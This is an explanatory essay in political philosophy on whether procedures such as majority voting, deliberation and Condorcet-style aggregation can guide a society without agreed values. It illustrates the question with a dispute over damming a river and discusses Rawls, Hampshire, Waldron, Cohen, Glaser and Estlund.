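# Steering a Society by Procedure Without an Agreed Account of Human Values

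## What it means to steer a society, and what counts as a procedure

To steer a society is to direct it, or some part of it, deliberately and over time, correcting course as results come in. Governments do this when they try to reduce unemployment or clean up a lake. The people they do it for disagree about what is good, and many are unsure. One response is to agree on a procedure instead of on values. A procedure sets out who decides, what information they use, what steps they follow, and how people can change the decision later. Whether that can be enough is an old question in ethics and political philosophy. Some writers think a society can manage with well-made procedures alone. Others think nobody can choose a procedure, or tell whether it is working, without a substantive account of values, meaning a statement of what is good or right that people can use to judge a decision however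 it was reached.

Suppose a government puts one authority in charge of a river valley. A dam would hold back the spring floods so that farmers could irrigate in August. It could also drive turbines, but these would earn the most if the authority saved the water for winter evenings, when households need electricity. Some residents want no dam, so that the gorge, the floods and the fish stay as they are. Engineers can work out how many hectares or megawatts each plan would yield, and they may agree on the figures, but the figures don't determine which plan to prefer.

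The authority has no agreed statement of what the river is for, but it has many procedures it could use. It could hold a referendum, pick a panel of residents by lot, survey people about what each plan is worth to them, auction the water, or try one plan for five years and then reconsider.

### The goal is the part in dispute

In *Steering*, the sociologist Renate Mayntz breaks the concept into four elements: a subject who steers, typically a government or public authority; instruments, in particular law; a policy goal; and an object, the group or process that the subject wants to change. Leaving the goal aside for now, the subject in the valley is the authority, its instruments are permits, prices and the gates of the dam, and its object is how people use the river.

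Mayntz's field developed in West Germany, where social scientists adopted the word *Steuerung* in the 1960s to translate the English "control". They had met the English term in the sociology of Talcott Parsons and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, whose name comes from the Greek for steersman. In Mayntz's account, steering requires an intention but doesn't have to succeed, so an authority that builds a dam for irrigation and ends up ruining the fields with salt has still steered.

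Many reforms of the period missed their stated goals, and political scientists' search for the reasons did a lot to shape the field. Mayntz lists many reasons. Planners had too little data or a wrong theory of cause and effect. They chose a poor instrument, or lacked the money or legal power to use a good one. The officials who carried out the policy had interests and convictions of their own, and the people it affected resisted. These are all failures to reach a given goal, so they can occur only once somebody has said what the policy is for.

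Mayntz, a founder of steering theory, noticed this gap and was partly criticising her own work. In *Zur Selektivität der steuerungstheoretischen Perspektive*, Mayntz (2001) argued that the theory had tacitly assumed a working democratic process that formulates the problems before planners start on them. Theorists of democracy did study that process, but the two fields had little contact. Her main worry was power, since politicians may care more about holding office than about solving problems. But the gap would remain even if everyone in the valley's authority were honest, because honest officials also need to know what to aim at. Mayntz (2009) points out in *Über Governance* that governing often means realising a value, such as environmental protection, or improving a service, such as energy supply, rather than solving a problem. In the valley, environmental protection and energy supply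 compete for the same water.

### A cake, a trial and a bet

How far a procedure can make up for a missing goal depends on whether there is a right answer for it to reach. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished the possibilities with three examples.

Several people want to divide a cake, and they think equal shares are fair. One of them cuts the cake and has to take the last piece. If the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible, the slices will be equal, because uneven slices would leave the cutter with a smaller one. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. People have a standard for the right result before they pick the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, when much is at stake.

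A criminal trial also has a prior standard: the court should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees that result, and an innocent person can go to prison even when everyone in the courtroom behaves properly. This is imperfect procedural justice. Lawyers choose rules of evidence by how often they lead to the right verdict, consistent with the law's other purposes.

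Pure procedural justice has no prior standard for judging the outcome. Rawls's example is gambling. A bet is fair, in his sense, when the expected gain is zero, which means *pw* = (1 − *p*)*l* for a player who wins an amount *w* with probability *p* and otherwise loses an amount *l*. Suppose ten people start with $100 each and make bets like this all evening, willingly and without cheating. They could end up with any division of the $1,000, including one player having everything, and whichever division results is fair, or at least not unfair.

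Pure procedural justice has two conditions. First, the procedure must actually be carried out. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so if that possibility were enough, a thief could justify keeping stolen money by saying he could have won it. Second, the background conditions must be fair. This mattered a great deal to Rawls because he wanted to treat the distribution of income and wealth as a matter of pure procedural justice, partly so that nobody would have to keep track of who has what from day to day. That worked only within a certain range of outcomes, and only in a society whose constitution and economic institutions were already just. He used substantive principles of justice to identify those institutions.

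According to the entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the procedures in the cake and trial examples are just because of the just outcomes they produce, whereas the outcome of a lottery, the entry's example of the pure case, is just because the procedure is just.

The decision about the valley could resemble any of these cases. If the farmers and the power company agree that each should have half the stored water, one of them can divide the year into two blocks and let the other choose. As with the cake, this works because they have already agreed on equal shares. It doesn't help the people who want no dam, because the river is either dammed or not. If there is a best plan, whether or not anyone knows it, a referendum is like a trial, and the voters can get it wrong. Utilitarians, who judge institutions by the total satisfaction they produce, see all of politics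 this way, and Rawls uses them as his example. If there is no best plan, the referendum is more like the bet, and whatever the residents choose is right as long as they really chose it under fair conditions. Much of the disagreement between the positions below is about which of these two descriptions fits.

### Three ways for values to be unsettled

Göran Hermerén and colleagues suggest that anyone facing an ethically controversial decision should ask what we know, what we want and what we can do before asking what we should do. In the valley, "what do we want?" can go unanswered for three different reasons, and a procedure has to do something different in each case.

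**People may not know what they value.** Economists often put a price on things like clean air or wild rivers by contingent valuation, which means asking people how much they would pay for a change. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that for goods like these no such figure exists until somebody asks. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked people to judge how serious a death from a given cause is for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had dollar values in their heads, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. For a death from alcohol, the average was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies values of about $910,000 and $8,900. In another study, residents of Toronto were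 willing to pay almost as much to maintain fishing in the lakes of one small area as in all the lakes of Ontario.

People do have real values about such things. Across the 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94, so they agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but they had no price in mind. Gregory and colleagues think people hold strong values about nature but have not worked them out in a form that a survey can use, so whoever designs the survey helps build those values more than uncover them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue more generally that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, and that people have to build specific preferences out of more basic values.

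This affects who gets heard in the valley. A farmer can say what an extra hectare of wheat is worth. Theresa Satterfield observes that the usual ways of asking pick up economic and biological benefits easily, but that people who hold wild nature sacred have trouble expressing this in their answers. So a procedure for people who do not yet know what they value has to help them work it out without deciding for them.

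**People may disagree.** In this case each resident is sure what matters, but their answers differ. Some of this is only a clash of interests. If the farmers and the power company both mainly want income, one can compensate the other, and that may end the dispute. But the residents who want no dam think the others are wrong about what a river is for, and asking everyone to reflect harder may only sharpen the disagreement. A procedure for this case has to produce a decision that the losing side has reason to accept while still thinking it mistaken.

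**Values may have no ranking.** This could be true even in a valley with one resident. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which do not reduce to one another or to a single master value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes it from relativism, because a pluralist can think that some value systems are wrong. The version that creates a problem for the valley adds that no common scale ranks these values in every conflict. Pluralists disagree about whether this follows from pluralism, and the philosopher James Griffin denied that it does.

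The best-known argument that two options can be neither equal nor ranked one above the other is called the small improvement argument. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better-paid legal career ought to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So, according to the argument, neither career is better and they are not equal either. The same reasoning applies to the river. If damming the gorge and leaving it wild were exactly equal in value, one extra megawatt should make damming the better choice, and hardly anyone would think that it did.

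The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out several replies. There may be a ranking that we don't know. "Better" may be a vague word, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which of the two options is better. Or, as Ruth Chang argues, there may be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". If the trouble is ignorance, people might find the best plan for the river through more inquiry, and the case becomes one where they do not know what they value. If the plans have no ranking, there is no best plan to find. A procedure could then rule out plans that are worse than some other plan on every count, but it would have to choose among the rest without a ranking.

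### Making decisions legitimate, making them good, and supplying aims

People who put their trust in procedures may be claiming any of three things for them, and often run the three together.

One claim is that procedures make decisions legitimate, so that even people who think a decision mistaken ought to accept it because of how it was made. Corey Brettschneider's *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory* describes a "pure" form of this view, on which legitimacy depends entirely on whether citizens with equal power followed a fair process. Its central question, in the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's phrase, is "who decides?" A pure proceduralist can say, for example, that the Texas law against gay sex, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2003, was unjust but still democratic. Brettschneider disagrees, because he thinks the equality and autonomy that give people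 a right to vote can also be reasons against what they vote for. But his objection doesn't remove the distinction between a just decision and a democratic one, since he too thinks that something is lost when a court overrules a majority, even a mistaken one.

A second claim is that procedures make decisions good. This can mean that they tend to find the right answer, as trials do, or that an answer is right because the procedure produced it, as with fair bets. Neither is the same as legitimacy. An engineer working alone might find the best plan for the valley but have no right to impose it, and a fair vote might give authority to a plan that everyone later regrets.

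The most ambitious claim is that procedures can supply aims. On this view, people in a valley who have no idea what their river is for could start a process and finish it with an aim. An ordinary referendum does not do this, because voters choose from a list, and whoever wrote the list had already decided which uses of the river were worth considering. The surveys that Gregory and colleagues recommend come closer, since respondents build up a value as they answer, but someone still chose the questions.

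Five positions on the whole question recur in the literature:

1. People who disagree about what is good can still share a fair way of deciding, and that is all they need to share.
2. A well-designed procedure can find good answers that nobody is yet able to state.
3. A society needs no common purpose, because general rules can let people pursue their own purposes without colliding.
4. A society can begin with rough aims, and find out what it should want by acting on them and correcting them.
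5. Nobody can design or judge a procedure without first having some account of what human life and society are for.

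## First position: a fair procedure is all that people who disagree can share

The farmers and the residents who want no dam may never persuade each other. They could still agree that nobody should decide before hearing everyone, and that each person's vote should count the same. The first position holds that this is enough for them to govern the valley together, and that they would be unwise to wait for deeper agreement. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire defended a version of this view based on how people argue, and Jeremy Waldron defended another based on what they need once the arguing is over.

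### Hampshire on hearing the other side

In his lectures *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) started from Plato's claim in the *Republic* that a just city and a just mind are alike because reason keeps the parts of each in harmony. Hampshire kept the comparison but thought there would never be harmony in either. People's strongest loyalties are to particular places, languages, rituals and people, and many ways of life define themselves by what they reject. He imagined telling a Catholic in Belfast who has chalked "Remember 1689" on a wall to forget old injustices and build a peaceful future. The Catholic would reply that a community that forgot them would no longer exist. More discussion won't necessarily bring people like this closer together.

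According to Hampshire, people who disagree still share a way of handling conflict. Almost every society needs a body to judge between rival claims, a council to discuss choices such as war or peace, and some kind of inquiry to work out what went wrong after a disaster. Each involves weighing opposed arguments, so the legal maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", applies to all three. The other rules, such as who sits on the council and what counts as winning, are accidents of history. But a court that refuses to hear one side is unjust in any society, and people can recognise this without agreeing about what is good. Hampshire thought even a duel had some of this fairness because, unlike an ambush, it gives both fighters an equal chance under known rules.

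Hampshire argued that even a fanatic who sees no value in fairness should accept this procedure, because the fanatic already follows the norm of hearing both sides in private thought. Children watch adults assert, contradict and decide, then learn to do the same silently, so private thinking is modelled on public argument. Plato's character Leontius, who is disgusted by corpses outside the city wall but also longs to look at them, has two sides to hear within himself. Everyone weighs pros and cons in this way, whatever they are trying to achieve.

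This may explain why the norm is so familiar, but it doesn't show that the fanatic is inconsistent. A tyrant could carefully consider every argument against flooding the gorge, including the ones his opponents would have made, and still forbid them to speak. Hampshire had a better argument in his earlier book *Innocence and Experience* (1989). As the philosopher Joshua Cohen summarises it in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), people with very different moralities agree that starvation, cruelty and humiliation are great evils, and they can see that societies need fair ways of settling disputes to prevent them. That gives most people a reason to support fair procedures. However, the argument begins with a list of evils, so it relies on agreement about more than procedure.

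Hampshire thought people could respect a process out of habit while detesting its results. He didn't think procedure always comes first, since most people would override it to prevent widespread misery or to save lives.

### Waldron on why judging by results restarts the argument

A hearing must eventually end, and then the valley's authority must either build the dam or not. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron asked how people should settle such a question when they have heard each other out and still disagree.

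He starts from two facts that he called the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics* describes them as a felt need for a common decision and disagreement about what it should be. People in the valley can follow different religions without deciding anything together, but they need a common decision about the river because there is only one. Latham-Gambi thinks theorists have paid too much attention to the disagreement and too little to the felt need to act together, which is fragile and has to be supported.

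Waldron then argues that people disagree about justice as well as about their interests. A farmer may think that those who have worked the land for generations have a right to its water, while another resident may think that no generation has a right to flood a gorge. Neither has to be selfish or stupid, because these are hard questions.

One way to choose a procedure is by its results, giving the decision to whoever is most likely to make it justly. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a test like this for disputes about the rights that democracy depends on, and thought courts would often pass it. In the chapter *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron objected that people who disagree about justice can't apply the test together. A libertarian would choose the procedure most likely to protect free markets, and a social democrat would choose the one most likely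 to reduce inequality. They would have to settle their dispute about justice before they could agree on a procedure for settling it. If they had already settled it, they must have used a procedure they hadn't chosen by its results.

People who disagree can still think that the procedure's result is wrong, and say so. Waldron expects citizens to argue passionately about justice because they want to get it right. But they have no shared test of results that they could use as a community.

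People who disagree also have reason to care how a decision is made, even when it is a good one. Waldron imagined the Queen imposing a more democratic electoral system on Britain by decree. New Zealand had chosen its new electoral system through two referendums. Waldron thought the British would still have lost something that the New Zealanders kept.

That leaves the choice of procedure. Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision who asks why those people got to decide instead of her, and why they didn't give more weight to the people who agreed with her. After a referendum, the others can answer that she did get to decide, along with everyone else, and that they gave her view as much weight as they could while giving everyone else's the same. Waldron thinks elected legislators can give roughly the same answer, because voters choose them by majority and they then decide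 by majority. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court also decide by majority vote, sometimes five to four, but they can say much less about why they should be the ones to decide.

So Waldron sees majority voting as more than a convenient way to end an argument. A group could also end it by obeying a single ruler, as Thomas Hobbes recommended. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's reply that giving votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons". A resident who loses the vote on the dam has at least had her judgement about justice treated as equal to anyone else's. (A coin toss would treat the residents equally too, which is one reason to doubt that equal treatment explains everything people value in voting.)

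Waldron doesn't think a majority should decide everything. If a lifeboat is too full and somebody has to go overboard, he thinks the passengers shouldn't vote on who it will be, but could fairly vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. It isn't clear how much this distinction matters, since everyone in the boat may know who the oldest person is, and voting for that rule would then amount to choosing that person.

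### May's theorem

Waldron says that majority decision is neutral between the options and treats the voters as equals, and he cites a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. Suppose the residents are choosing between a dam and no dam, and each of them votes for the dam, votes against it or abstains. A voting rule takes all of these votes and gives a result, which can be a dam, no dam or a tie. May asked which rules meet four conditions:

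- **Decisiveness.** The rule gives exactly one of the three results for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who cast which vote. If two residents swapped ballots, the result would be the same. A rule that gave landowners two votes each would fail.
- **Neutrality.** If everyone switched sides, the result would switch too. A rule that required two-thirds support for a dam would fail. With 60 votes for the dam and 40 against, there would be no dam, and if everyone switched sides there would still be no dam.
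- **Positive responsiveness.** Suppose an option is tied or winning, and one person changes their vote in its favour while nobody else changes. Then that option wins outright.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. If we write each vote *d* as +1 for the dam, −1 against it and 0 for an abstention, the result is the sign of the sum *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ, and a sum of zero is a tie.

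The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose there are 40 on each side. If everyone switched sides, neutrality would require the result to switch. But there would still be 40 on each side, so anonymity would require the result to stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one person who had abstained now votes for the dam, positive responsiveness means the dam wins 41 to 40, and more votes for it can't make it lose. The same reasoning works for any numbers and for either side.

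None of the conditions mentions rivers, farming or justice. People can accept all four without taking a view on the dam, as Waldron's argument requires. But accepting them still requires some values. Someone who thinks engineers should have extra votes will reject anonymity. Someone who notices that a dam can be built later but a drowned gorge can't easily be restored may reject neutrality and ask for a higher threshold for approving the dam.

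The theorem also takes the voters and the two options as given. Waldron, in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, defines majority decision as a way for a designated set of voters to make a yes-or-no choice, so someone must first designate the voters. Choices among three or more plans raise further problems.

### Cohen's objection

Hampshire limited agreement to procedures because he thought moral disagreement ruled out agreement on much else. In a review of a later book by Rawls, he wrote that outcomes are always open to dispute "but processes need not be". Cohen thinks this limit is wrong, because if people with opposed moralities can agree on a fair democratic procedure, they can also agree on some substantive matters, such as freedom of religion. Someone could accept this conditional claim and conclude that they can agree on neither the procedure nor the substantive matters.

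Cohen asks why the procedure matters to people. Hampshire's side says that people can reasonably insist on being heard, but not on winning. Cohen thinks it's reasonable to insist on being heard partly because people's moral and religious convictions give them strong reasons to speak about public affairs. But those convictions also give them strong reasons to worship and to speak about nonpolitical matters. If their convictions are a reason to give them a say, they are also a reason to leave them free to practise their religion. Cohen adds that anyone who agrees to give every adult fair access to politics can't then argue, within that process, that some people's interests count for less.

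Cohen's best example is a society where everyone agrees to settle disputes democratically. A majority passes a constitutional amendment that requires people to worship on Sundays. The minority keep all their procedural rights, since they can still vote, stand for office and campaign for repeal. But their religion requires them to worship on another day, and they see this as an obligation, not a preference they could bargain over. Cohen thinks they would be more likely to accept a procedure that kept their worship out of the majority's reach than one that allowed such an amendment.

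A defender of pure procedure might suggest a special rule for religious matters, such as a two-thirds majority, and say that it is a fairer procedure for a divided society. Cohen replies that this "gives away the game", because the reason for thinking the rule fairer is that freedom of religion is important, which isn't a procedural reason. May's theorem leads to a similar conclusion. A two-thirds rule isn't neutral, so its supporters have to explain why it should favor one option.

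Cohen also thinks that Hampshire's view contained more substance than he admitted. In *Innocence and Experience*, Hampshire said that slavery, royal absolutism, unregulated factory labour, the denial of fair opportunities to women and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes were unjust everywhere. An unconstrained majority could vote for any of these, so Cohen concludes that Hampshire must have meant a procedure in which people give each other reasons, and in which nobody can find an adequate reason for such practices.

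The best reply to Cohen accepts most of this. Waldron agrees that the respect for people that justifies giving them a vote also supports other rights, and that majority decisions aren't legitimate in a community that denies some of those rights. But people who agree that such rights exist will still disagree about which rights these are and what they require. Everyone in a society might support freedom of religion, for example, and still disagree about whether it lets people use peyote, an illegal drug, as a sacrament. They can't settle this by appealing to freedom of religion, because they disagree about what it means. They need a procedure, and Waldron's argument for majority voting applies again.

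This is a good reply about who should decide hard cases, but it weakens the original position. On this view, people share some values as well as a procedure, and they use the procedure when those values don't settle a question. The reply also does little for the minority in Cohen's example, because compulsory Sunday worship isn't a hard case. Waldron's objections to judges don't help here either, since Cohen says that he isn't arguing for courts and that other institutions might protect religion as well.

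Cohen's argument is weaker when he extends it to support Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. He reasons that equal political rights are a public recognition of each person's worth, and that a fair distribution of wealth would be a further recognition of it. A libertarian could support equal votes but deny that recognizing people's worth requires anything like the difference principle. Denying religious liberty is much harder to defend, because a libertarian would have to explain why a person's convictions entitle them to a vote but not to their own day of worship.

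### When a majority votes to exclude a minority

Suppose the dam would flood a village upstream, and the other residents vote to take away the villagers' right to vote. Hampshire could object on his own theory's terms, because the majority has stopped hearing the other side. He saw no special merit in a policy's popularity and thought the value of a democratic constitution lay in defending minorities. He would normally accept losing a fair vote, but not if the policy was so evil that this outweighed the claims of fair procedure.

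Waldron has more trouble with this case, because he says everything people disagree about in good faith is "up for grabs" in a democracy, including democratic rights. His answer depends on whether the villagers had the right to vote to begin with.

If they never had it, their position is like that of women when only men could vote. Waldron finds it plausible that a majority of men has no moral right to decide for everyone whether women may vote, but he adds that this doesn't give a king or a court that right. Even a vote to include women would have the same defect, because women would have taken no part in it. He calls this a "legitimacy-free zone", where people can at most hope that a legitimate system somehow emerges.

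If the villagers had the vote until a decision took it away, they took part in that decision on equal terms. By Waldron's reasoning, it was legitimate even by their own standards, and they can challenge only the decisions made afterwards, including any decision to give them back the vote. So a fair procedure can be used to end itself, and there may then be no fair procedure for restoring it. A supporter of the first position can still call the exclusion unjust on the grounds that the villagers are their neighbours' equals, but the procedure is based on that value and did not establish it.

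Waldron also responds more broadly to fears about the tyranny of the majority, arguing that losing a vote isn't the same as being oppressed. He distinguishes the "decisional" minority, who voted for the losing side, from the "topical" minority, whose rights the vote was about. A man who votes for women's rights and loses is in the decisional minority, but nobody has taken away his rights. Waldron worries mainly about cases where the two minorities coincide and the decision is unjust, as when white legislators outvote black legislators in favor of white privilege. He thinks such cases should be uncommon in a society where most people care about each other's rights, and he limits his argument to societies like that whose elections and legislatures work reasonably well.

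In the valley, the villagers all vote against their own exclusion and nearly everyone else votes for it, so the people who are outvoted are also the people whose rights are at stake. Waldron did not intend his argument to cover such a place. But this means that it works best where people already share a commitment to one another's rights, which is much more than a shared way of counting votes.

### Glaser's open proceduralism and the citizens it needs

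The political theorist Daryl Glaser (2026), in *Introduction to The Substance in Liberal Democracy*, defends a moderate version of the first position called "ideologically open proceduralism". Under it, political equals choose freely between ideologies, and nobody builds a particular conception of the good or the just into the institutions they use to choose. Glaser argues against "substantivists", including some liberals, who do want to build one in. Glaser also wants people to have real equality of political opportunity and real chances to take part, not just formal rights.

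Glaser's *The substantive purposes of democracy* (2026) argues that because we are uncertain about what is good or just, voters should decide as much as possible about what kind of society they have. A constitution therefore shouldn't entrench rights to large-scale property, because this would forbid too much, or positive social and economic rights, because this would dictate too much.

This is demanding for voters. In *Navigating procedural democracy* (2026), Glaser says they don't have to be impartial, and political campaigners can legitimately pursue their ideology with passion. But they have to respect the rules and judge conduct objectively, which presumably means condemning a rigged count even when it helps their side. Ideally, they also have some doubt about whether their beliefs are right and how they could know, so that they don't feel compelled to break the rules to win. Egalitarians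 have to accept fair wins by inegalitarians. Glaser thinks they can do so sincerely, because they believe in procedural equality itself, not just as a means to an equal society.

Hampshire and Waldron demanded less doubt from citizens. Hampshire relied on habit and familiarity, and Waldron's citizens can be quite sure they are right as long as they give their opponents an equal say. A resident who thinks the gorge is sacred might find either of these easier than doubting it. If people lack the right dispositions, Glaser thinks a government can do little about it. In *Conclusion to The Substance in Liberal Democracy*, Glaser (2026) says that liberal democracy welcomes the support of a liberal society but can't engineer one "beyond narrow limits".

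In *Defending democracy*, Glaser (2026) also considers what to do when a popular movement threatens to replace democracy with an authoritarian regime. Some liberals support "militant democracy", repressing such movements before they can win. Glaser warns that this can turn into another kind of substantivism, and that it relies on the same elites whose power people were angry about. It is usually better to respond politically to people's grievances, especially as some may be justified. Hill and Nicholl's *An Alternative Model of Democratic Self-Defence* questions the usual association of militant democracy with substantive views and proposes a procedural version.

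In the valley, Glaser would advise trying to win over the neighbours who want to exclude the villagers, and considering repression only as a rare last resort. Somebody would still have to judge when that point had come, and they couldn't leave it to a majority vote if the majority was the threat.

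## Second position: a procedure can find good answers nobody can yet state

Waldron defended majority voting because it treats people as equals. But if the residents of the valley cared only about equal treatment, they could decide about the dam by tossing a coin, which would cost less than a referendum and give nobody more influence than anyone else. The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), thinks people cannot accept this, and that their reluctance shows they want more from a vote than fairness. They also want the decision to be right, and they expect voters to do at least a little better than a coin.

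Supporters of the second position believe that a well-designed procedure tends to find good answers, and that people can have reason to rely on it even when none of them could say beforehand what the good answer is.

### What a coin toss leaves out

A supporter of the first position can reply that a coin toss ignores everyone's reasons. It favours no voter and no option, so it has something like the anonymity and neutrality in May's theorem. But it isn't positively responsive, because a resident can't affect how the coin lands by changing her mind about the dam. If treating people as equals means giving their judgements equal weight, a coin toss doesn't treat them as equals, because it gives their judgements no weight.

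Estlund answers that anyone who wants the result to depend on people's judgements has already gone beyond fairness, because they are using a standard for results: a decision should match what more people favour. He also describes fair procedures that do involve people's judgements. The residents could hear everyone out, then toss a coin between the plans that still had at least one supporter. Or they could all throw darts at a board marked with the plans, and adopt the plan with the most darts. Everyone would have an equal chance to use their skill, as in a debate. If we think a debate is a better way to decide than a dart contest, Estlund says, it must be because persuasion has more to do with good reasons.

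This works against someone who says that voting is valuable only because it is fair. It works less well against Waldron, who can say that counting people's judgements respects those people whether or not their judgements are good. Estlund accepts that this kind of value exists. Letting pupils plan their own school prom can be worthwhile even if their discussions don't lead to a better prom, because they come to understand the choices. But he doubts that this value is weighty enough to be the basis for a whole society's laws.

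### A right answer that nobody has written down

Estlund calls his view epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) and models it on the jury trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours still have no right to punish him themselves, and if it convicts an innocent one, a jailer who privately disagrees still shouldn't free him. But if the court had decided by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why the neighbours or the jailer should respect the verdict. So a verdict gets its authority from the trial's tendency to find the truth, and keeps that authority, within limits, even when the verdict is wrong.

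Estlund thinks laws work in the same way. A law has authority when it comes from a procedure that does better than chance and is the best, or nearly the best, of those that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept. The requirement that they could accept it is meant to rule out government by experts. Estlund doesn't deny that some people know more than others about what should be done, but he asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people will dispute any list of the wise, but they can accept a vote without settling who belongs on that list.

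This also separates Estlund from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that a decision is legitimate only if it is correct, and that an outvoted citizen should therefore conclude that she was mistaken. Estlund thinks she should obey but need not change her mind. *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, of which 999 are true. You cut the deck and get "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible", on which you had no firm view. Estlund thinks you could accept that the card is almost certainly right and still not share its judgement, because it hasn't made assisted suicide seem permissible to you. Many people would say that being 99.9% sure of something is the same as believing it. But if Estlund is right, a procedure could find a good answer without showing anyone why it is good.

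The second position depends on there being a right answer for the procedure to reach, just as the defendant in Rawls's example of the trial is either guilty or not. Some plans for the river must be better than others, whether or not anyone can say which. Estlund's assumption is modest, since anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already believes in one truth of the kind he needs.

Still, choosing a plan for the valley is harder than deciding a trial. The law defines theft, so jurors only have to work out what happened. The residents also disagree about what would make a plan the best. And if the pluralists who think such plans have no ranking are right, a vote can't be more accurate than a coin toss.

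### Condorcet's jury theorem

Estlund also considers a procedure he calls "Queen for a Day", which picks one resident at random for each decision and lets her make it. This is fair, and a popular plan is more likely to be chosen than an unpopular one. He knows of no strong moral argument against it, so his case for voting depends on whether voting is more accurate. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is usually called the jury theorem, which seems to show that voting is more accurate.

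Suppose there are two options, one of them better, and each of three voters independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a queen chosen at random from the voters. With 11 voters the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters about 98%.

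This happens because the share of right votes in a large group tends to be close to 60%. Among 101 voters we expect about 61 right votes, give or take five, and the number rarely falls below 51. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,000 voters will be right about 98% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35.2% of the time, and among 101 only about 2%. The residents would then do much better to toss a coin or choose the option the majority rejected.

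Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, says that people who think about a question could easily do worse than a coin flip, because their views form systems, and a bad system can give the wrong answer every time. If most people in a society are racist or sexist, for example, a coin flip might well do better than they do on questions about race or sex. He also points out that when two parties in a legislature always vote against each other, they can't both be better than random.

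Whether voters do better than random also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the best plan is no dam, and each resident has a 40% chance of preferring it, a 30% chance of preferring a high dam and a 30% chance of preferring a low one. With all three plans on the ballot, a random guess is right one time in three, so the residents do better than random, and in a large vote the best plan will usually come first. If the ballot asks only whether to build a dam, a random guess is right half the time, so the same residents do worse than random, and a majority of 101 of them will be right about 2% of the time.

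The theorem also assumes that the votes are statistically independent, so learning that Jane got a question right doesn't change the chance that Joe did. Their votes can fail to be independent even if they have never met. If they are so alike that they always vote the same way, and each is right 60% of the time, then counting both votes is no better than counting one. A majority vote of 101 such people would be right 60% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their votes were independent.

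Errors don't have to be this closely correlated to do damage. Suppose the residents vote on 100 questions. On 80 of them, each voter has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20 touch on a prejudice that most voters share, and each voter's chance of being right falls to 20%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 voters will be right on practically all of the 80 questions and wrong on practically all of the 20, so it will be right about 80% of the time, and adding voters won't raise that figure.

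For reasons like these, Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem and puts more hope in discussion, which the theorem leaves out. Several blind men who have each touched a different part of an elephant may all vote that it isn't an elephant, and counting their votes won't correct the mistake. If they tell each other what they felt, they might work out what it is. Experiments on deliberation can help show how often political discussions go this well.

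### Checking reliability without an answer key

Whether a large majority is almost always right or almost always wrong depends on whether its members are each slightly more or slightly less likely to be right than a coin flip. We can test weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather. To test people voting on what a river is for, we would need a list of right answers, but they are voting because they disagree about what those answers are.

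This is a serious problem for the second position. It resembles Waldron's objection to choosing procedures by their results, but it would arise even for a single person deciding whether to trust a procedure. It also means that an outvoted resident who is sure the dam is wrong can reject the result by concluding that the voters must have been worse than random this time. As Estlund says, the resident has no firmer basis for the probabilities in the theorem than for her own judgement that the result is mistaken.

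Estlund replies that we can often judge a method without knowing the answers. For example, we can predict that students who studied for a biology exam will do better than those who didn't, even if we haven't seen the exam. He imagines a discussion in which everyone has an equal chance to speak, nobody can threaten anyone, and people attend equally to every contribution, and he argues that it would tend to reach good decisions whatever the right standard of justice is. Real politics can't copy this discussion, and sometimes shouldn't try. If one side uses threats, the other may get closer to the result of a fair discussion by pushing back than by continuing to reason politely.

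But we know that studying helps with biology because teachers have marked many biology exams. Estlund also assumes that the people in his imaginary discussion tend to recognise good reasons, which is a large part of what he needs to show on questions of value. He replies that scientists are in the same position, since they check one method with another and eventually have to trust some method that they can't check. That's true, but everyone can see when a theory of eclipses fails, even the people who believed it, and it is much less clear what would count as a failure for a theory of what rivers are for.

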